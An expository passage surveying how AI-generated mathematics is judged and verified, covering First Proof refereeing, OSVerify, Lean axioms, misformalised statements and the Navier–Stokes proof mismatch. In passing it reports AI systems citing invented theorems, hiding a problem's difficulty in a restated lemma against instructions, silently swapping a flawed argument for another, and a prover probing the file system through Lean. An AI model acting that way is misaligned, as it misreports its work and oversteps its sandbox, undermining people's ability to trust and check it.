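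A simpler result in the same paper carries over better. A proof checker can't help anyone choose between two ideas of what is valuable if they agree on which statements are correct, because it gives the same answers under both. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an equation that includes π, the golden ratio and the zeta function. A computer verified it at once, but it amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. Information about value has to come from examples of valuable mathematics. They suggest keeping a full archive of what a system generates and a much shorter selection for people to read.

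### Do people and language models agree?

Developers increasingly use language models to choose which conjectures deserve attention, so it matters whether the models' judgments match people's. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compares language models with two groups of people, recruits from a crowdsourcing site and competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting. But most didn't reproduce the spread of human opinions, and they only weakly matched people's reasons for finding a problem interesting.

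The spread of ratings matters because an average can hide disagreement among readers. If half of the readers rate a problem 20 out of 100 and the other half rate it 80, a model that always predicts 50 matches the average, but no reader gave that rating. A filter built on that model would treat the problem as mediocre, though half of the readers would be keen to see it. Interest in a research conjecture may also differ from interest in a problem written for people to solve, because it depends more on the conjecture's consequences.

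Agreement on particular problems doesn't mean that a model can state a good general rule, either. The scoring functions that GPT-4o wrote for FERMAT were on average little better than random choice. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, they tended to give higher scores to concepts with long constructions and many connections, which led the program away from textbook concepts.

### Does a score just reward resemblance to the past?

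All three recent approaches rely on mathematics that people already value. FERMAT gets points for reaching textbook concepts, Das's scoring method averages the marks of 18 famous problems, and MECA's first test is to reconstruct published results. A fair objection is that such scores would rank a competent variation on a familiar theme above an idea that founds a new subject. Wong and colleagues want problems whose proofs could reorganise the language of a research area, and resemblance to the existing language seems a poor way to find them.

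One reply is that rediscovery is only a test. There is little reason to trust a scoring function on unfamiliar concepts if it can't find the primes, whose importance is undisputed. This is reasonable, but passing the test doesn't show that the function works on concepts that aren't already in textbooks. Li and colleagues' result about proof checkers suggests another reply. If information about value can come only from examples, any judge, human or machine, has to learn from past mathematics, and the useful question is which features of it to learn from.

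Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest measuring how much a theorem shortens other proofs, a feature that doesn't involve resemblance. Suppose a lemma takes 40 steps to prove and ten later theorems need it. Proving it again each time would take 400 steps, while proving it once and citing it in one step each time takes 50. A statement made by joining two known theorems with "and" saves nothing, because anyone who has both can join them in one step. This matters because such statements multiply quickly. Ten theorems give about 100 pairs, those give about 10,000, and the next round gives 100 million.

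The measure could give a high score to a strange-looking theorem that turned out to be useful, but the score depends on which proofs are counted. Counting the proofs in today's literature favours tools for existing subjects, so part of the objection stands. If the program's own proofs are counted instead, a lemma can score highly by shortening arguments that nobody wants. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore also ask for independent checks on a program's choices, including evaluation by people.

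## What does it take to check a proof or a counterexample without formalising it?

When an AI system claims to have settled a conjecture, the work of checking depends mostly on the kind of answer. A finite counterexample is usually the easiest to check. One example is Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a single polynomial map of degree 7 in three variables. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, and the conjecture implies that a map whose determinant is a nonzero constant never sends two points to the same place. To check the counterexample, one computes the determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. This is routine algebra and doesn't depend on how Claude found the map. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical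 Research*, a group verified the counterexample within a day, using the proof assistant Isabelle.

When a counterexample is an infinite family, nobody can check every member individually. The counterexample needs a proof that all members have the claimed property, and someone has to check that proof like any other.

### The unit-distance disproof

A counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture had to be an infinite family of point sets, because the conjecture concerns how the number of unit distances grows with the number of points. It states that n points in the plane have at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs exactly one unit apart, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. OpenAI (2026) explains that n points in a line give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n.

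Rescaling the grid gives more pairs at distance 1. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √1105 apart if their horizontal and vertical gaps a and b satisfy a² + b² = 1105. Since 1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24², there are 32 steps of this length from any point, counting signs and order. Shrinking the grid so that √1105 becomes 1 gives every point away from the edges 32 neighbours at distance 1, or 16 pairs per point, since each pair contains two points. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points has about 15 million such pairs.

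For n = 1,000,000, 16 pairs per point gives about n^1.2 pairs in total. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the exponent falls towards 1 as the grid grows. In a grid of a trillion points with the same scaling, 16 pairs per point gives only n^1.1. Numbers with more representations than 1105 give more pairs per point, but they need larger grids. The best construction known before May 2026 gave n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C, and this exponent also tends to 1.

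OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The older construction relies on the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with whole a and b, because factorising 1105 in them gives its representations as a sum of two squares. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose extra symmetries allow many more differences of length one. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Sawin's refinement shows that 0.014 works. With that value, n^δ doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could confirm the result by plotting points and counting pairs. A reader has to follow the argument that suitable number systems exist, which uses algebraic number theory rather than geometry. The best upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3), so the true growth rate is still unknown.

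A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists nine of them, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Tim Gowers and Sawin. OpenAI's announcement relies on their reading and mentions no formal proof. Their reading is still strong evidence that the proof is correct, because the group covered both fields involved. Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. However, very few machine-written proofs will be read by nine mathematicians of this calibre.

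### First Proof, before and after refereeing

The First Proof challenge gives a better idea of how much work ordinary checking takes. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers had unpublished proofs of all ten lemmas, each at most five pages long, and anyone had a week to look for their own. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Publicly available models had solved two problems in the organisers' own tests, and outside groups added only one.

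These scores are uncertain because there was no official grading and because the companies ran their own systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to clarify proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI initially believed its proof of the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

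*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which had stricter procedures. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, after checking that several leading models could not solve them in 30 minutes. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. They gave the solutions random animal names to hide which system had written them, and two or three experts in the field refereed each solution. A technical fault reduced the number of solutions from 40 to 39.

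| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Solutions in the first two columns count as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. A flaw was minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to review the correction. The Momus team reported faults that had corrupted its run, so Momus's score may be too low.

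The computing bill doesn't include the experts' time. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days. If all of them worked both days, they spent 60 person-days, or about one and a half per solution and three and a half per solution that passed. This was fast for the field, where refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The article quotes the organiser Lauren Williams, who calls grading AI solutions a "painful, thankless task".

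### Why the wrong proofs took so long to read

Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A referee therefore can't judge a proof by how careful most of it looks, and has to work out where the real difficulty lies. Many of the worst gaps were behind a citation:

- On a geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.
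- On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (that is, with possible exceptions too rare to affect any probability). Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem, and the organisers say that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.
- ProofCouncil cited two papers for a "fact" that neither of them proves in general. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time on how one might prove it.

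An invented theorem is the easiest of these to catch, because the reader only has to open the cited paper. The last takes the most work, since the referees were in effect doing the missing research.

Correct solutions could also be slow to read. One used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Another justified (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, a step no mathematician would write out. None of the solutions to a problem about folded strips had a diagram. One referee considered a solution technically flawless but so tangled that it was hard to check line by line.

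In the third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, the organisers changed the scoring to discourage answers that wasted referees' time. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an admittedly partial answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and three other systems four, three and none. Siege, which solved three, declined to answer five, so referees had only five answers to read to find its three correct proofs. The problems and scoring differ from June's, so the higher scores don't measure exactly how much the systems improved.

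Checking can stall without a panel of referees. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write proofs and another look for mistakes, until the second accepted the proof or the attempts ran out. GPT-5 then translated the proof into Lean, and a person compared the formal statement with the original. In the abstract, they claim to have solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But in a notice above the abstract, dated 7 November 2025, they warn that none of the "proofs" should be taken as correct for the moment. The formalisation, partly done by hand, was taking much longer than expected, and they were still asking experts to help identify which proofs were correct. Any reader who wanted to use one of the results therefore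 had to check it first.

### Can AI systems do the refereeing?

A group at Stanford University developed OSVerify to reject as many wrong proofs as possible before a person reads them, while losing very few correct ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that it is easier to confirm a particular error than to find one. OSVerify therefore splits the job in two:

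1. A language model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and lists anything that might be a serious error.
2. For each item on the list, a model with access to the full proof decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times. If the share of "substantial" verdicts for any one item reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

The group tested this on 35 correct and 59 flawed solutions to First Proof problems. They used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a model's reach, and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. Asking the model 16 times whether the whole proof was valid and counting the votes caught 36% of the flawed solutions. OSVerify caught 58%, which would leave a human reader with about 25 flawed proofs instead of 38.

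That is a useful saving, but it is far from enough to replace the reader. If only 1% of the incoming proofs were correct, as in the earlier illustration, the reader would still get about 44 flawed proofs for every correct one, compared with 67 under voting. Performance could also be worse on new proofs, because the group set the thresholds using the same solutions it used to report the results, and with only 35 correct solutions, the 5% limit allows just one wrong rejection.

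*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that the company's own models had overlooked these mistakes. Shurui Liu wrote the *Notes* and helped develop OSVerify, so the *Notes* and the OSVerify paper aren't independent sources. Both say that experts confirmed the errors, but neither the *Notes* nor the paper's main text names the experts. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision. I think the errors are probably real, since anyone can check such specific claims against the preprints. But the OSVerify paper's account of this case doesn't say how many of the tool's other alarms were false.

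*To Err Is Human* (2025) counted false alarms from a GPT-5 checker that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of the possible mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%. This figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, and errors in formulas and tables are often easier to confirm than gaps in a research proof.

### Why twelve reviews can be worth little more than one

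The Manin constant conjecture, about a number attached to elliptic curves, had been open for more than 50 years. In October 2026, Ping Nie (not the Nie of the OSVerify paper), who had never studied number theory, obtained a proof by prompting AI systems. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that Chi then ran 12 independent checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. According to the *Notes*, which also list Claude Fable 5.1 among the models, none of the 12 found an error in an early draft. Although it ran on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and that people had also missed.

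Liu is an author of both the draft and the tool, so the test wasn't independent, and one case can't show that OSVerify is the better reviewer in general. It does show that 12 reviews that find no errors can still be weak evidence that a draft is correct.

If each review had a 50% chance of catching the error, independently of the others, all 12 would miss it once in 4,096 cases. But suppose the reviewer has a 98% chance of catching each error in the easier half and a 2% chance of catching each one in the harder half, which still averages 50%. All 12 reviews would then miss a harder error 78% of the time, so they would miss about 39% of all errors.

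Real AI reviewers are probably closer to the second case. A model that rereads a proof has the same training and sees the same plausible wording, so it is likely to accept the same bad step. Models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text, and switching between them helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. When Nie and colleagues took up to 64 votes from one model, the share of flawed proofs it caught rose at first and then levelled off. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a proof, but they don't expand the range of errors it can find.

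Changing the reviewer's task seems to help more than repeating it. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole First Proof solutions, it rated a random flawed one as more suspect than a random correct one 68% of the time. When it judged specific proposed errors, it ranked a random serious error above a random one of the others 90% of the time. However, OSVerify can't reject a proof for an error that its first step doesn't list, and this was already the bottleneck on one of the group's other benchmarks.

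Human referees can also influence one another, so the First Proof organisers allowed them to ask each other only for mathematical clarification and told them to make their own judgments. Their reports are now useful for testing AI reviewers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 16 of the June solutions, with 24 known errors. Only three of the 16 solutions are correct, so wrongly rejecting one of them would raise the measured rate of wrong rejections from 0 to 33%.

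### Yang–Mills: 1,147 pages for five physicists

Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' description of the forces between elementary particles. One Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof was 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI kept it private while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

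The June round of First Proof gives a rough idea of the size of this job. Solutions there had at most 12 pages, so 1,147 pages are equivalent to at least 96 solutions. If each takes two or three readers a combined day and a half, checking them all would take 144 days of expert work, or 29 working days for each of the five. The real figure is probably higher, because later parts of a single long proof depend on earlier ones.

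The committee released the manuscript and several assessments after about a month. According to Peter Woit of Columbia University, the assessments mostly check whether the statements proved in Lean match what the text claims. They deal with "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has no matter particles. The manuscript also covers a theory with quarks and a larger one that OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit calls the committee's assessments of both highly incomplete.

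Woit called the announcement a publicity stunt. He denied that the pure Yang–Mills material solves half of the prize problem, and said that the larger theory can't be the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field. He also objected to the secrecy, which kept outsiders from challenging the claims for a month. The committee replied that it had neither expected nor asked for the result, and had felt responsible for checking such an important claim carefully before distributing it.

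This would be a good reason to hold back an unannounced proof, but OpenAI had already publicised the result, so the delay withheld only the evidence. Woit thinks the larger theory is very probably worthless, but he bases this on what he calls a quick look, so neither side has yet reviewed that part of the manuscript thoroughly.

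## What does a formal proof guarantee, and what does it leave to be checked?

According to Woit, the Yang–Mills assessments mostly deal with whether the Lean statements match the manuscript. Lean can't check this itself, because it verifies only that a proof establishes a given formal statement.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's kernel essentially checks whether an expression has a given type. In most programming languages, types are things like "whole number" or "text". In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or term, of that type. Here is a complete example:

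`theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Here p and q stand for any two statements, ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of "p and q" that the theorem takes as given. This proof is a pair in which `h.1` proves p and `h.2` proves q. The term after `:=` reverses the two parts, which makes it a proof of "q and p". The kernel would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, because `h.1` proves p and the first part must prove q. Similarly, a proof of "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and a proof of "for every n" is a function that turns any number n into a proof for that n.

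People and AI systems rarely write long terms directly. They mostly use tactics, which build the terms for them, and the kernel checks the result. A faulty tactic or an unreliable AI system can waste time, but it can't get a wrong proof accepted unless the kernel is also faulty. The kernel also accepts clumsy proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the terms in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

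Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the ones that a theorem depends on. In ordinary mathematics, there should be at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups related objects together, two related objects give the same group.

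Any other entry in the list needs an explanation. The most common is `sorryAx`, which comes from `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean assumes whatever the missing proof should have shown, so `theorem oops : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry` compiles with only a warning. A theorem can also depend on `sorry` indirectly. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a lemma about arithmetic progressions that has a faithful Lean statement and no `sorry` of its own, but depends on another result that has one. Projects can also declare their own axioms, which Lean accepts without a warning. The tactic `native_decide` adds an axiom too, because it runs compiled code and trusts the answer.

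### Hypotheses that nothing can meet

A theorem can pass all these checks and still say nothing. A careless translator might write Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, like this:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : 2 ∣ n) (hn : Nat.Prime n) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  absurd ((Nat.prime_dvd_prime_iff_eq Nat.prime_two hn).mp he) h.ne
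```

The translator meant to require only p and q to be prime, but also required n to be prime. The theorem assumes that n is even and greater than 2, and the only even prime is 2, so no number meets all the hypotheses. The last line of the proof derives this contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms. The translator could catch the mistake by trying to show that the hypotheses hold for n = 4, which fails because 4 isn't prime.

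*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces a real error in FormalSLT, a Lean project on statistical learning. One of the project's theorems is about a sequence of random amounts, such as a gambler's winnings in each round. Each amount must average zero, given everything known before the round. But the formal version also required the amount to be known before the round. An amount that is already known and averages zero is zero, so the theorem covered only sequences of zeros. The developers fixed this by letting each amount become known one round later.

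### What comparison tools check

A dishonest or confused solver could change the statement, so the person who posed the problem keeps a trusted copy. A comparison tool takes that copy, which has `sorry` in place of the proof, and the solver's file. Lean's developers provide one called `comparator`, which *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites. It checks three things:

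1. The solver's theorem has exactly the same statement as the trusted copy, including the definitions that the statement uses.
2. The proof depends only on permitted axioms.
3. The kernel accepts the proof.

The definitions matter because a solver's file could define "prime" to mean "any number", and the theorem would look the same. The checks should run in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run commands. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover, mentions that the model tried to explore the file system through Lean.

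If all three checks succeed, the reader doesn't need to read the proof, only the statement and the definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. These are usually a small part of a project. For example, the main theorem of one project on Brownian motion depends on 227 definitions and results. The tool in *Lean Atlas* (Qiu et al., 2026) narrows these to 14 that a person should review.

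The reader still has to know Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the seemingly true claim that n − 1 is less than n fails when n = 0.

It also helps if somebody else wrote the statement before the solver started, because then nobody can have adapted it to suit the proof. The Formal Conjectures repository, a public collection of Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind researchers and outside volunteers, exists partly to provide such statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that formal proofs have confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem in geometry, using statements that were already in the repository.

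### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on the same repository. The system receives a Lean file that states the target theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go, and may edit only the marked parts of the file. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, write partial proofs, compile them and revise them using Lean's error messages. The full version can also send smaller goals to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. It keeps a shared stock of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look. At the end, a validator checks that the theorem statement has not been altered.

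The group ran the full version on all 353 Erdős problems then in the repository, and it solved nine. Experts on the team then compared each of the nine formal statements with the original conjecture. They didn't need to read the proofs, because Lean had already rejected every faulty one. The nine results cover seven numbered problems, because two problems contribute two parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problem, and Erdős never posed one of these variants. Still, both parts of Problem 12 had been open for 56 years.

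A simpler version, without AlphaProof or the shared stock, also solved all nine problems but cost more on the harder ones. The group tried it only on problems the full version had already solved, so this doesn't show which version would solve more.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 for each of the 353 attempts, the nine solutions would cost about $11,800 each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the paper on Epoch AI's test with 68 open problems, gives a similar figure of roughly $10,000 per solution, based on a budget of $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

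Some of AlphaProof Nexus's first "solutions" were correct proofs of the wrong statement. Problems 125 and 741(i) ask about the density of certain sets of whole numbers, and the formal versions used natural density, the value that a set's share of the numbers up to n approaches as n grows. This value doesn't always exist. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 56% of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11% of those up to 9,999. The share keeps swinging between about 5/9, the set's upper density, and 1/9, its lower density, so the set has no natural density. A question about natural density can therefore have an easy answer that doesn't settle the intended question. After the system proved the versions with natural density, the wording was changed to lower density for Problem 125 and upper density for 741(i), and the system solved the corrected versions too.

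Something similar happened with a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then found a candidate counterexample to the intended version, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that the counterexample was valid.

AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts resemble the flawed solutions that the First Proof referees had to read. It often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when the prompt forbade this. In other cases it relied on "known" lemmas that did not exist. In Lean, both faults leave a `sorry`, so the program rejected these attempts without human help.

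The group also tried 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A language model had translated these statements, so the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that people then confirmed were correctly formalised and previously unproved. It also proved Graffiti's 1996 conjecture about the largest number of end points that a tree inside a graph can have.

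### How often formal statements are wrong

The Formal Conjectures repository has the longest record of misformalisations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) counts 511 fixes and 3,604 statements as of 2 October 2026. *Formal Conjectures* gives 291 fixes and 7,559 statements, including nearly 3,000 supporting ones such as tests. The first count gives about 14 fixes per 100 statements and the second about four, so the ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

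*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalisations into three groups by the source of the error. In the first, the original statement was clear and the translator got it wrong. In the second, the original left out a detail, and in the third, it wasn't what its author intended. At least 83% of the 291 fixes belong to the first group. Formalising a problem can also improve the original statement, as happened with Problem 978. Erdős asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides. For f(n) = 8(n⁵ + 2), the degree is 5 and every value is a multiple of 2³, so the answer is trivially no. Repeated attempts to formalise the question led to a corrected version that excludes such polynomials.

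Browning and colleagues worked much more carefully. They spent ten months translating by hand the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and reviewed every translation. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, which the group confirmed and corrected before release. For another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem itself lacked a hypothesis, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0.

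A statement with a missing hypothesis is usually false, so it can't be proved, and a prover may even find a counterexample. The Formal Conjectures team regularly runs AI provers on the repository to find such mistakes. An unnecessary hypothesis makes a theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof can hide the mistake. The formal version of Problem 124 had an unnecessary hypothesis, but the AI-written proof happened not to use it.

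Paper2Lean, a system that translates whole papers into Lean, allows its provers to request extra assumptions after repeated failures. An extra assumption is legitimate if the paper makes it elsewhere, but not if it supplies what the proof should have shown. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, ran the system on 20 optimisation papers and had four experts compare the results with the originals, with two experts per paper. The experts judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 497 items, which would make it 95.2%.) All the unfaithful items had complete proofs that Lean accepted.

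| Source | What the figure counts | How the mistakes came to light | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal Conjectures repository, as counted by Browning and colleagues | Fixes to all versions so far | Contributors, reviewers and AI provers, over more than a year | 511 fixes, 3,604 statements |
| *Annals* dataset | Main theorems, after human review | AI audits that people confirmed | 11 of 50 wrong |
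| Paper2Lean | Definitions, lemmas and theorems, before any human correction | Two experts per paper | 21 of 494 unfaithful |

This table does not show that Paper2Lean translates more accurately than the *Annals* team. The units differ, and a paper's main theorem is usually harder to state than a typical lemma. Paper2Lean also worked in a single field and could draw on a library of background results. In the repository, one statement can need several fixes, and nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

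The error rate depends heavily on whether it is counted by item or by paper. In Paper2Lean, 4% of items were unfaithful, but they were spread across seven of the 20 papers, so 35% of papers had at least one. The rate also depends on how thoroughly the statements are checked. The *Annals* team had already reviewed its statements without noticing the 11 mistakes, so human review alone would have given a much lower rate.

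### Two proofs of the Navier–Stokes result

Even a correct formal statement doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI announced on 8 September that one can when an outside force drives the fluid, and released a paper and a Lean proof (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the paper has 166 pages and that writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours.

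There is good reason to trust the formal statement, because it comes from the Formal Conjectures repository and OpenAI changed only technical details such as notation. However, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, audited its axioms and compared its statements with the official problem.

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper. They first show with a small example how this can happen. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of this and asked for the argument in Lean. The "proof" used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and p(0) is 1. The model silently replaced the argument with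 one based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so anyone who took the certificate as evidence for the original argument would have been misled.

In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two differences between the paper and the Lean code. One is in a lemma about undoing a derivative on a torus (a square whose opposite sides count as the same line). To control the first m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input and the code uses m + 5. Both arguments sum terms over a grid of frequencies. At distance r from the centre, the terms shrink like 1/r³ in the paper and 1/r⁴ in the code. The number of grid points at a distance of about r grows like r, so the sums behave like those of 1/r² and 1/r³, which are both finite. The code's bound is weaker because it needs one more derivative of the input, but it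 was enough for the rest of the Lean proof.

The other difference is larger. In a step about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. The code's bound depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's bound, and it doesn't imply the paper's bound.

Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper's proof is wrong, and Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible and consistent with the company's description of the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results", since those results could be formalised using different arguments. But it also means that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's reasoning. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is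 true, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work, because Lean has checked only the version with m + 5.

This happens because an AI system that has to produce a Lean proof of a given theorem succeeds when the code compiles, whether or not the proof follows the paper. If the paper's argument has a gap, the system has to depart from it. Translating the Lean proof back into English would give a text closer to the code, but somebody would have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, even with an oracle that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out tools that work well on ordinary papers.

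### Matching papers with code

LeanTrail, the tool that Venturim and colleagues developed, checks how much of a paper a Lean project really covers. It works through the paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems one at a time:

1. It searches the project for the 20 Lean declarations with the most similar wording and names.
2. A language model compares their statements with the paper's and classes each as equivalent, partial or unrelated.
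3. A conventional program follows the dependencies of each declaration to see whether any of them leads to a `sorry`.
4. Fixed rules combine the two answers into one of five labels: formalised, statement only, partial, blueprint only or missing.

The language model never receives the result of the third step. Although it could misinterpret a theorem, it can't cause an unfinished proof to be counted as finished.

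In one project, LeanTrail labelled the main theorem "partial" because the Lean version puts two phrases in a different order, which makes it much weaker. In the paper, there is a single constant c that works for every set A and every number N. In the Lean version, whose proof is also unfinished, for every A and N there is some c, so c can be different each time. Similarly, "everyone has a birthday" is weaker than "there is a day on which everyone has a birthday".

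Venturim's group tested LeanTrail on 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail chose the right label for 91.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and for 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half of the items were missing from the Lean projects, and those were easy to recognise. Only seven were fully formalised. With Gemini, 18% of LeanTrail's "formalised" labels were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were wrong, but LeanTrail found only about half of the items that should have had that label. The group advises having a person confirm every "formalised" label.

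LeanReviewBench tests the language model's part of this job. Qiu and colleagues searched the histories of 18 Lean projects for places where developers had changed the meaning of a statement, and built 197 test cases. Each contains a claim in ordinary mathematical language, its Lean version and the definitions needed to read it, but no proofs. In the FormalSLT case, this selection reduced 119 files to about ten definitions and statements. GPT-6 Astra proposed a label for whether each claim matched its Lean version, and a person decided the uncertain cases, which gave 87 matches and 110 mismatches. Some of these reference answers may therefore contain the model's systematic errors.

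GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of six models, agreed with the reference answers in 82.7% of cases. Always answering "mismatch" would have scored 56%. The model's accuracy and its F1 score of 0.844 (a standard measure that combines missed mismatches and false alarms) imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 matches.

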